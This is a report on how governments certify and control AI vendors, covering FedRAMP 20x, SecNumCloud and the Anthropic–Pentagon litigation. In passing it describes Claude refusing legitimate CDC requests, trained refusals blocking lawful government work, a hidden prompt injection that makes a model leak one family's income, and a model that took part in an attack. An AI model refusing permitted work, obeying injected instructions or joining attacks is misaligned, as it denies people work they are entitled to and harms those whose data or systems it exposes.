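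Class A certification deserves the most caution because it relies on an existing audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial review of a company's controls. The vendor does not have to hire a FedRAMP-recognized assessor to check its package. The seven Class A indicators include automated account management but not just-in-time access. FedRAMP acknowledges the limits of the outside framework and intends Class A certifications to be temporary.

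### Whether 20x would have caught the GCC High problem

Microsoft would have found it harder to spend five years discussing diagrams under FedRAMP 20x, because vendors must submit working checks and a package that shows the state of the service within the previous seven days. For Classes B to D, a recognized assessor must also have completed or updated an assessment within the previous three months. From January 2027, the yearly independent assessments must cover every indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

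However, the vendor designs the checks. If the hourly program checked only people's accounts and not those used by software, it would report a perfect score for six months even if an automated account held full administrator rights the whole time. Someone would have to read the program's code to notice the omission.

In its review of the pilot for moderate-level services, which drew 14 submissions, FedRAMP (2026) said that reviews went faster when the assessor had examined that code. It also said that assessors "faced a lack of clarity" about how deeply and widely they should test. Bergin made a similar complaint about the diagrams, but the lack of clarity matters more here because the assessor is still working for the vendor.

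20x also relies on the older Rev5 process to review the underlying cloud infrastructure. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* explains that the first three phases covered only services running on infrastructure that already had a Rev5 certification. An AI company can therefore have up-to-date automated evidence about its own software, while the servers it runs on were assessed through the kind of review that GCC High went through. FedRAMP plans to add rules in 2027 for companies that run their own infrastructure.

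The program has few people to do the checking. Waterman said in September 2025 that its $22 million budget had been cut in half that January and its headcount had fallen from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*. He hoped to bring the headcount back up to 43 but said "hiring is hard." ProPublica later reported a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and a staff of roughly two dozen.

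FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 144 authorizations in the 2025 fiscal year, about two-fifths as many as in the program's first 13 years combined. Automated evidence can't explain most of that increase, because the first 20x pilot had produced only 12 authorizations by the end of that year. Reviewers almost certainly spent less time on each package, which may mean that they cut out wasted work or that they looked less closely. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says the program's oversight is stronger now than when GCC High arrived in 2020.

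### The fast track for AI

In August 2025, FedRAMP opened a fast track limited to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, and set five criteria for it (FedRAMP, 2025).

1. The service has the account features large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated account creation, usage analytics and role-based access control, which ties each user's permissions to a job.
2. The vendor guarantees that it will separate and protect customer data, and that nothing a model learns from training on those data will leave the customer's environment without permission.
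3. At least five major agencies want the service, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
5. The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The first two criteria deal with access and data, mostly from the customer's side. Role-based access would let the benefits office stop a caseworker from opening a supervisor's files, but it would not keep the vendor's engineers from reading what the caseworker typed. The data guarantee explicitly covers training, but the criteria do not specify which of the vendor's staff may open prompts and logs, or for how long.

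These criteria only determine which vendors go first. A vendor on the fast track still had to submit everything the first 20x pilot required, so the omission is less serious than it would be if these were the full security requirements.

According to FedScoop's *Perplexity for Government*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and the AI search engine company Perplexity became the second AI platform cleared for it in November 2025.

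### Where the AI vendors stand

Perplexity has since moved ahead of OpenAI in FedRAMP certification. In spring 2026, its FedRAMP Marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, listed it in Class B with one agency authorization. By early November, it was the first company to earn a Class C certification under the final 2026 rules, and EconoTimes reported three authorizations. Will reported that the certification lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use the product.

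As of November 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. The companies earned these certifications before FedRAMP finished its rules and will have to meet the final version to keep them. At least one Anthropic product was among the nearly 100 that had begun the process.

A vendor's place in 20x is a poor guide to how much agencies use its models. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's government platform already offered one of the company's newest models. Vendors can also reach agencies through Rev5 or through a cloud company that has its own authorization.

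FedRAMP says that products with pilot certifications have "already seen wide-scale usage across government", though it lacks the data to show this properly in the Marketplace. If the full review of a popular AI service found a serious gap in 2027, FedRAMP would have to choose between approving the service and disrupting agencies that already depend on it, as it did with GCC High.

FedRAMP 20x does not yet offer a certification for systems whose failure could kill people. In the autumn, FedRAMP proposed a Class D pilot for at most ten services. Applications would be accepted from December 1 to 4, and final packages would be due in March 2027. Only companies with a full Class C certification before December 1 could apply, so OpenAI's pilot certification would not have been enough.

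### The Defense Department's Impact Levels

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. The Defense Department adds its own requirements and rates cloud services on a separate scale of Impact Levels. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* explains that FedRAMP chose the word "classes" partly to avoid confusion with Impact Levels.

The department uses four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because it merged the others into them. Level 2 is for public information and other low-sensitivity material. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records or technical data that the law restricts. Level 5 is for more sensitive controlled unclassified information and for unclassified national security systems, and it requires stricter separation from other customers. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and system administrators need security clearances.

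The levels therefore deal more directly with the vendor's staff than the FedRAMP classes do. But a rule about staff works only if the department knows who does the maintenance, and it took a ProPublica report to reveal that Microsoft was using engineers in China on defense systems.

A Class C certification doesn't qualify a model for the classified networks at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

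### What authorization leaves untested

A certification covers a service, and the vendor can put a new model inside it without a new review. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) classifies changes by how much they alter the service's risks, and it treats two kinds of AI change very differently.

If a vendor adds an AI feature that handles agency data in a new way, for example by training on it, the vendor must give notice 30 business days before starting and again ten business days before. If it adds a new model to an approved AI service without sending data anywhere new, it only has to give notice within ten business days after finishing. It doesn't have to tell agencies about routine fixes, and a vendor could plausibly count a small change to a model's standing instructions as routine.

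The rule makes sense for protecting data, since the data stay where they were. It does much less to protect the decisions an agency makes with the model. At the benefits office, a new model that is harsher about missing rent receipts could process claims for two weeks before the notice arrived. The notice would include the reason for the change, an impact analysis and the approver's name, but the rules do not require the vendor to compare the new model's answers with the old one's.

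Agencies have already received new models this way. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that the GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. A few weeks earlier, one of those models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

FedRAMP has a reasonable case for letting vendors give notice of changes instead of seeking approval. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that agencies should get "the latest capabilities without undue delay" and that vendors must still manage changes strictly. Delay is also risky, because a new model may be better than the old one at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document, and an agency waiting months for approval would have to keep using the weaker one.

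FedRAMP leaves the remaining risk with the agency. The pilot version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, says agency officials "are expected to account for the risk" of vendors changing their services. But FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May 2026 preview of the rules, bars agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". The benefits office could still test a new model itself, but it might need that finding before it could make the vendor hold back each new model until the tests were finished.

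FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators cover matters such as accounts, network traffic, logs, backups and staff training. One requires vendors to automate the testing of changes as they deploy them, which could include tests of the model, but FedRAMP sets no standard for how a model should behave. A service could pass every check and still run a model that reveals one family's income after reading a hidden instruction in another family's application, an attack that requires no stolen password or unpatched server.

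The certification also doesn't cover an agent's permissions in the agency's own systems. The indicator on privileged access applies to accounts within the vendor's service, but the benefits office issues the agent's login to the payment system. FedRAMP tells agencies they must decide whether a product suits their own configuration, integrations and data. If the office lets the agent create, approve and send payments, the vendor's certification remains valid, and the office's authorizing official has to catch the mistake.

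## Whether foreign laws and ownership should limit a vendor's access

A court can order even a vendor with an excellent security record to hand over a government's data. If an American company holds French tax files, the order may come from an American judge, and the French government may never hear of it. FedRAMP can largely leave this problem aside because US agencies mostly buy from American companies, but other governments often can't.

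France has gone furthest in dealing with vendors' exposure to foreign law. Its rules limit who may own a cloud provider, where the provider's administrators work and what its foreign suppliers can access. Germany, Britain and Australia mostly want the buyer to know about that exposure and decide whether to accept it.

### What the CLOUD Act can compel

Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from March 2018, US authorities can compel a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve or hand over a customer's communications and records that the provider possesses or controls, whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Richard (2025) quotes this central provision in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee.

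Investigators need a warrant from an American judge and reasonable grounds to think the information is evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. But according to Richard, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, wherever the servers are. China and India also have laws that can force companies to hand over data.

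Suppose the benefits office were in Lyon and kept its files in a data center near Paris owned by an American company. A judge in Virginia issues a warrant, and an engineer at the company's headquarters logs in and copies a family's file. The company can do this even though the disk stays in France, because it controls the account. To prevent this, the office would have to stop the company from being able to log in or to read the files.

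If only the office holds the encryption key, the company can hand over nothing but scrambled text. This protection is harder to maintain with AI services because a model normally needs readable text. Without special hardware, whoever runs the servers can usually read the family's file while the model processes it.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On June 10, 2025, a Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector.

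According to the Sénat's official summary of the inquiry, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, Carniaux was asked to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it" (in French). heise online's *Not sovereign* adds that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body that serves schools and town halls. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes another part of the testimony: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

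Carniaux was describing a legal duty, and he did not say Microsoft had ever handed over French government data. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* also reports the company's defense that it had kept European customers' data in the EU since January 2025 and that no such request had affected a European company in recent years. Keeping the data in the EU does little to protect it from the CLOUD Act. The lack of requests is better evidence, but outsiders can't easily check it because American courts can forbid a provider from telling a customer about an order.

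The inquiry most harshly criticised the handling of France's health data platform, which officials put on Microsoft's cloud in 2019. The health ministry said that only Microsoft met all its requirements. Documents the inquiry obtained suggested that time and money had mattered more, since a French alternative seemed secure enough but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Officials had planned for Microsoft to host the platform for two years. In April 2026, TechCentral.ie (2026) reported the platform's move to Scaleway, a French company.

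### How SecNumCloud limits foreign control

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, gives to cloud services. The French government has told ministries since 2021 to use qualified services for sensitive data on commercial clouds, and a 2024 law made this binding. An order applying the requirement took effect in late August 2026, according to *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (Boero, 2026).

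The last chapter of ANSSI's *SecNumCloud référentiel d'exigences* (2022) contains its rules on foreign law, including limits on ownership. The provider must have its headquarters in an EU country. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. These shareholders also can't have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

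The location rules require the provider to store and process customers' data in the EU, along with technical data such as logs and access settings. Its administrators must also work from there. Support staff may work elsewhere under tighter conditions. If an engineer in Seattle needs to open the Lyon office's data to fix a fault, the office must first consent. The engineer must have passed a background check and connect through a gateway where a second vetted person watches live and can block any action. The permission ends when the repair is finished. This applies separation of duties to a single repair, and it works as long as the person watching understands the commands.

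Foreign suppliers can still provide technology, but they must be technically unable to obtain customers' data. The provider must also be able to keep its service running without a given supplier, using its own staff or at least two other companies, unless that supplier is itself qualified.

The rules on encryption keys are looser. Providers must encrypt stored data, for example with a separate key for each customer, and keep the keys in a secure container. Their infrastructure may use only certificates from authorities in EU countries, and those authorities must generate the master keys in the EU with the provider present. But the customer doesn't have to hold the keys, so a qualified provider may be able to read the Lyon office's files, and France is relying on American courts having no power over that provider.

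SecNumCloud also requires a provider to list the access rights that no one person should hold together, and to check the list whenever it gives someone a new right. This requirement is more concrete than anything in the FedRAMP 20x indicator on privileged access.

The framework dates from before governments bought large AI models, and its inspection requirement doesn't fully cover them. Providers must be able to inspect incoming software in an isolated area to confirm that it is authentic and harmless. When a new version of a model arrives, they can confirm who sent the file, but nobody can tell from the weights how the model will assess a claim, so someone has to test it.

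### Rules in other countries

The other regimes give the customer more of the decision.

| Regime | Foreign ownership and law | Who may administer the service | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecNumCloud (France) | Caps on non-EU shareholders | Administrators working in the EU | ANSSI qualifies the service |
| C5 (Germany) | Provider discloses which laws apply to it | No nationality rule, but controls on privileged access | An auditor attests, and the customer judges |
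| Cloud security principles (UK) | Buyer considers where data sit and under which laws | Buyer considers how the vendor screens staff and protects administration | The buyer |
| IRAP (Australia) | Agency considers the risk of foreign control | Assessor examines controls on privileged access | An assessor reports, and the agency authorizes |

American cloud companies can satisfy Germany's C5, Britain's 14 principles and Australia's IRAP without changing owners. C5 is a catalog of criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes its principles as guidance and issues no certificate. Under IRAP, assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate check a service against the government's security manual.

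The EU tried to settle the question with a single certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS). ANSSI had long pushed for a scheme that matched its own rules, and a version described by Scalingo, a cloud company, included those rules at the highest of three levels. Governments disagreed about whether to shut out American providers, a 2024 draft dropped the sovereignty rules, and the scheme stalled.

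On June 3, 2026, the European Commission tried again by proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that the proposal is widely seen as the EU's first attempt to make sovereignty requirements binding law instead of voluntary certification. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the proposal's four levels.

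1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from non-EU countries.
3. The provider also meets criteria on EU ownership, control and staff.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from non-EU countries.

An American company's data center near Paris might reach the first level, but the company would find the third very hard to reach. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, member states would have to assess the risks to critical public services and use the levels to guide what they buy.

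The Commission's motives are partly industrial. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes the Commission's concern that European providers' share of their home market has fallen from about 29% in 2017. The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) points to an "open source first" principle for procurement, which would trouble companies that sell proprietary software, presumably including AI companies that keep their weights secret.

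### Whether the protection is worth its price

Supporters of these limits worry about losing access to software as well as about disclosure of data. The Senate inquiry feared that a foreign government could put pressure on France by using French data or restricting software that France depends on. The risk of restricted software has seemed more plausible since Washington's ban on Anthropic, which showed that a political dispute can interrupt the supply of a model even to the vendor's own government.

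The most measurable objection is cost. Richard cites the French national auditor's finding that qualified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. France's competition authority also warned that the investment needed for qualification could push young European companies out of the market, though they are among the companies the policy is supposed to help.

Trade law also limits the policy, because France's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement let it exclude foreign bidders only for an overriding reason of public interest. Even ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate committee that foreign powers don't find all public data equally interesting. The bill originally protected all public data in the cloud, so committee members narrowed it to sensitive data, exempted towns of fewer than 30,000 people and delayed it until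 2030.

How far foreign laws and ownership should limit a vendor's access seems to depend on the data involved. A foreign intelligence service might want a whole population's health records, but it probably has little use for a small town's swimming pool bookings. A benefits office's files fall somewhere in between, since they would show where a dissident who had fled to France now lives.

Critics also object that shareholders' nationality doesn't show whether a company's systems are secure, since a company owned entirely by French citizens can still leave a server unpatched. BSA (2021), a software industry group, favored the parts of SecNumCloud based on international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which any company can try to meet. This is a strong objection to the ownership caps, but SecNumCloud also requires a yearly audit by an ANSSI-approved firm and an independent review after any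 major change that could affect the service. FedRAMP now requires only notice of many such changes. A weakness of both programs is that vendors hire their own auditors.

Some companies have tried to avoid the choice by having a European firm run American technology. S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defense company Thales, which owns the majority, received the qualification in December 2025 for a service built on Google's technology, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. Google Cloud says the partner-run cloud is not connected to its own and that customers' usage doesn't appear in Google's billing console.

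The Senate inquiry had already rejected this kind of compromise in 2025, when it discussed Bleu, a similar venture in which Orange and Capgemini run Microsoft's software. It objected that the American supplier could still cut off the technology. A European operator protects well against disclosure, because Google can't hand over data it can't reach. But if Google stopped sending updates, S3NS would eventually be running old software with known flaws, although it could keep the service going for a while.

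### Which models governments can get

For sensitive data, a French ministry's realistic choice of advanced model is one from Mistral, a French company. In April 2026, officials from the state's digital directorate told a parliamentary inquiry that one service shared between ministries relies on Mistral's models and on computing from Outscale, a French cloud company (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). Outscale's *Benefit from the first SecNumCloud 3.2 qualified public cloud* advertises AI chips on the company's SecNumCloud-qualified service.

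Other ways of accessing Mistral's models need more care because the company running the servers differs, even though the models are French in every case. *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* (Boero, 2026) reported in September that Numspot, another French cloud company, would offer Mistral's models as a managed service. The partners had only begun the process of getting that service qualified. In July, Microsoft and Mistral had announced a "sovereign" offer on Microsoft's cloud, including a disconnected version. *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* (Belfiore, 2026) pointed out that this offer does not meet the French definition of "sovereign".

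GPT, Claude and Gemini do not appear to be available on any SecNumCloud-qualified service yet. Gemini may be the closest, since *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) listed the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, among the services S3NS planned to add.

SecNumCloud doesn't ban American models as such. OpenAI could deliver its weights to a French operator and keep no access to the machines, but OpenAI would be trusting a company it doesn't control with its most valuable asset. The operator would also need a plan to keep its service running if OpenAI withdrew, probably with a second model ready.

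How much ministries lose by using Mistral depends on the job. Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in October that the company's new large model did very well in cybersecurity tests but was weaker at programming. The Lyon office, which needs a model to compare rent receipts with tax records, might never notice that weakness. A ministry rewriting its 30-year-old payroll software probably would, though it could use an American model if the code and test data weren't sensitive.

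Governments in Germany, Britain and Australia have a much wider choice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold C5 attestations and IRAP assessments for their clouds and sell the leading American models through them. An agency still has to check that the assessment covers the model it wants. Germany may soon have a stricter option. Thales is preparing a second Google-based cloud there, designed to meet C5 and a newer German framework called C3A. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales Announces Strategic Partnership with Google Cloud* describes it as available in preview, with general release expected by the end of 2026.

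## What a vendor can change or switch off after its model is deployed

When an AI vendor's model runs on someone else's isolated network, the vendor's main remaining power over its customer is to withhold the next version, much like Google's power over S3NS. A vendor that hosts its own model can do much more, and can do it immediately.

| Where the model runs | Read prompts | Change the model | Block a request | Cut off service |
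| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's own cloud | Yes, unless the contract and the engineering prevent it | Yes, at any time | Yes, with filters that act in real time | Yes, within minutes |
| Government region run by a cloud company | Usually only if the cloud company passes them on | By sending a new version for the cloud company to install | By training the model to refuse, or through filters on the cloud company's servers | Only through the cloud company |
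| Isolated classified network | No | By sending a new version for the customer to test and install | Only by training the model to refuse | No, but it can withhold new versions |

These are the usual arrangements, and a contract or an engineering choice can change any of them. A vendor that hosts its own model could stop the benefits office's agent over an unpaid invoice. If the model ran on an isolated government network, the vendor could object but couldn't stop the agent from drafting payments.

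### Claude Gov on classified networks

The best public evidence about a vendor's powers after deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. The lawsuits concern Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the military has used through partners' platforms since March 2025.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't interrupt anything.

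Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, so these limits were promises in a contract.

Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors operate the systems and could have contradicted him, and they did not. The government's lawyers relied on his account of how the department tests new models, and eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

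### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that it would run and update its own safety filters around them.

A vendor that runs a filter on its deployed model can use it to block requests that the model would have answered, and can tighten it overnight without any training. Anthropic had no such filter on Claude Gov. On paper, the company that the Pentagon accepted had more direct control over its product than Anthropic, which the Pentagon expelled.

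OpenAI had less reason to use that hold because it had agreed that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. Amodei doubted that the filters would do much. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, he called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival on the day it took over his company's work.

Technical control alone therefore does not easily explain the Pentagon's choice. If officials mainly feared that a vendor would interrupt an operation, they should have worried more about OpenAI's filters than about a static copy of Claude. They apparently trusted OpenAI not to interfere but did not trust Anthropic, and trust became central to the government's case in court.

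### How a new model replaces the old one

Anthropic updates a deployed Claude model by training a new one to replace it completely, rather than by patching it. Judge Lin described how each new version gets onto the Pentagon's systems.

1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or a main contractor.
2. Cloud companies and the department test its security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people.
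3. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
4. The department approves the model for operational use and retires the old one.

This arrangement separates duties fairly well, because the company that builds the model cannot install it. It is much stricter than FedRAMP's rule, which lets vendors install a new model and notify agencies afterward. But it depends on having enough testers to meet the Pentagon's 30-day target.

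The route also weakens one of the Pentagon's early claims. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned in a memo that Claude could "drift", meaning it could get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. A deployed Claude model doesn't take in new data from Anthropic and cannot change on its own. Michael's warning would apply better to the benefits office if its agent ran in the vendor's cloud, where the vendor could replace the model.

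### Refusals that come with the model

A vendor with no access to a network can still affect what happens on it, because it trained the model. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office asks the agent for a list of every claimant born in Iran. The agent declines because its training made it cautious about sorting people by national origin. Nobody at the vendor saw the request or intervened, and the agent would have refused even on a computer with no internet connection.

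Anthropic deliberately trains this sort of caution into Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company has disabled specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom".

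A principle like that could plausibly affect how a model handles surveillance work, even when the work is legal and the contract allows it. An officer can read a contract to learn what it forbids, but it is much harder to predict how a model will respond when privacy conflicts with helpfulness, such as when someone asks it to trace a suspect's phone calls.

In at least one documented case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose scientists ask about dangerous germs as part of their work. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the unwanted refusals, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

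The CDC case supports the Pentagon's worry that a vendor's general safety training can unintentionally block legitimate government work. It also supports Anthropic's reply that a version made for the customer solves most of the problem, since the military was already using Claude Gov.

### How the dispute unfolded

The Pentagon's records show no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy included the two limits throughout this time.

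The trouble began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department could get an exception to one of the two, but would have to call Anthropic in real time to ask for it. Having to make that call during a missile attack would have been an alarming prospect.

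A misunderstanding may have made matters worse. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it.

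Defense Secretary Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order on January 9. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept those terms. Amodei refused on February 26.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors.

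The written justification came afterward, in a four-page memo from Michael dated March 2 and a formal determination that Hegseth signed on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes with separate routes for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In the California case, Lin issued a preliminary order on March 26 blocking the government's actions. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the exclusion under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single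 private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

While the cases went on, other parts of the government were talking to Anthropic about Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited news reports that even the Pentagon's National Security Agency started using it in April.

### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier in order to protect sensitive systems, and they look much alike. The differences decided the two cases.

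| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Enacted in 2010 for the Defense Department | Enacted in 2018 for federal agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
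| What they might do it to | The design, operation or maintenance of a national security system, among other stages | Much the same stages, plus disposal and retirement, for covered information technology |
| The result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute, but Congress must get an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent threat can delay |
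| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

"Adversary" is a narrow word that few people would apply to an American company arguing about its contract, but "any person" includes Anthropic.

The verbs "subvert" and "manipulate" matter just as much. To subvert a system is to undermine it, usually in secret. "Manipulate" can also mean tampering, as when someone manipulates a witness, or it can simply mean handling, as when a surgeon manipulates a joint. If Congress meant handling, then training a model to refuse certain requests is manipulation almost by definition. If it meant tampering, an openly announced restriction doesn't qualify.

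The last verb in each list makes a smaller difference. Anthropic could argue that a model has not "degraded" when it refuses a task as designed, but it would have a harder time arguing that nobody has manipulated the model's function.

Both statutes also require the official to find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". That condition should matter a great deal when the supplier has offered to leave quietly, as Amodei had.

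### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that § 3252 deals with covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not agree to, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

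She also found that the government kept changing its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

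The remaining issue was trust. The government said it could no longer rely on Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, given the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin answered that many technology suppliers could slip something into an update if they wanted to, and that Anthropic was unusual only in disagreeing publicly with the department. Michael's email of March 4 did not help the government's case, because someone who believed that a company might sabotage weapons systems would not usually send it a friendly contract draft two days later.

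She found that Michael wrote the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations require one from the under secretary for intelligence before anyone applies the label. Michael said a reorganization had moved this work to his office, but the regulations had not changed. Separating these duties is meant to keep a negotiator from treating a stubborn counterpart as a security threat, and a second official might well have asked why an ordinary contract termination wouldn't be enough.

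Lin thought ordinary termination would have been enough. The government replied that termination would not have removed Claude from products that contractors build for the military. Lin pointed to existing rules that keep barred companies out of subcontracts, but the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf items. A standard AI model might fall under that exemption, so the government's point about subcontractors is stronger than her treatment of it suggests.

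She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a hearing. Her ruling cancels the § 3252 label and the ban on contractors, and stops the agencies that took part from carrying out the president's order, but it doesn't require anyone to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

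The majority read "manipulate" broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the definitions the judges used. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a company that trains a model to decline certain work has manipulated the model's design to deny a function. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

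The evidence they relied on was mostly about training. Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door and no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny recounts that the judges did not really dispute this but thought it missed the point. They reasoned that Anthropic reshapes the model's behavior in every new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

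The need for updates is the strongest part of the government's case. A military that refused all updates would be safe from Anthropic's later choices, but within a year or so it would be using a much weaker model than its opponents. It therefore needs each new model from the vendor, and each reflects the vendor's views at the time about what an AI should refuse to do. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued similarly, in the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

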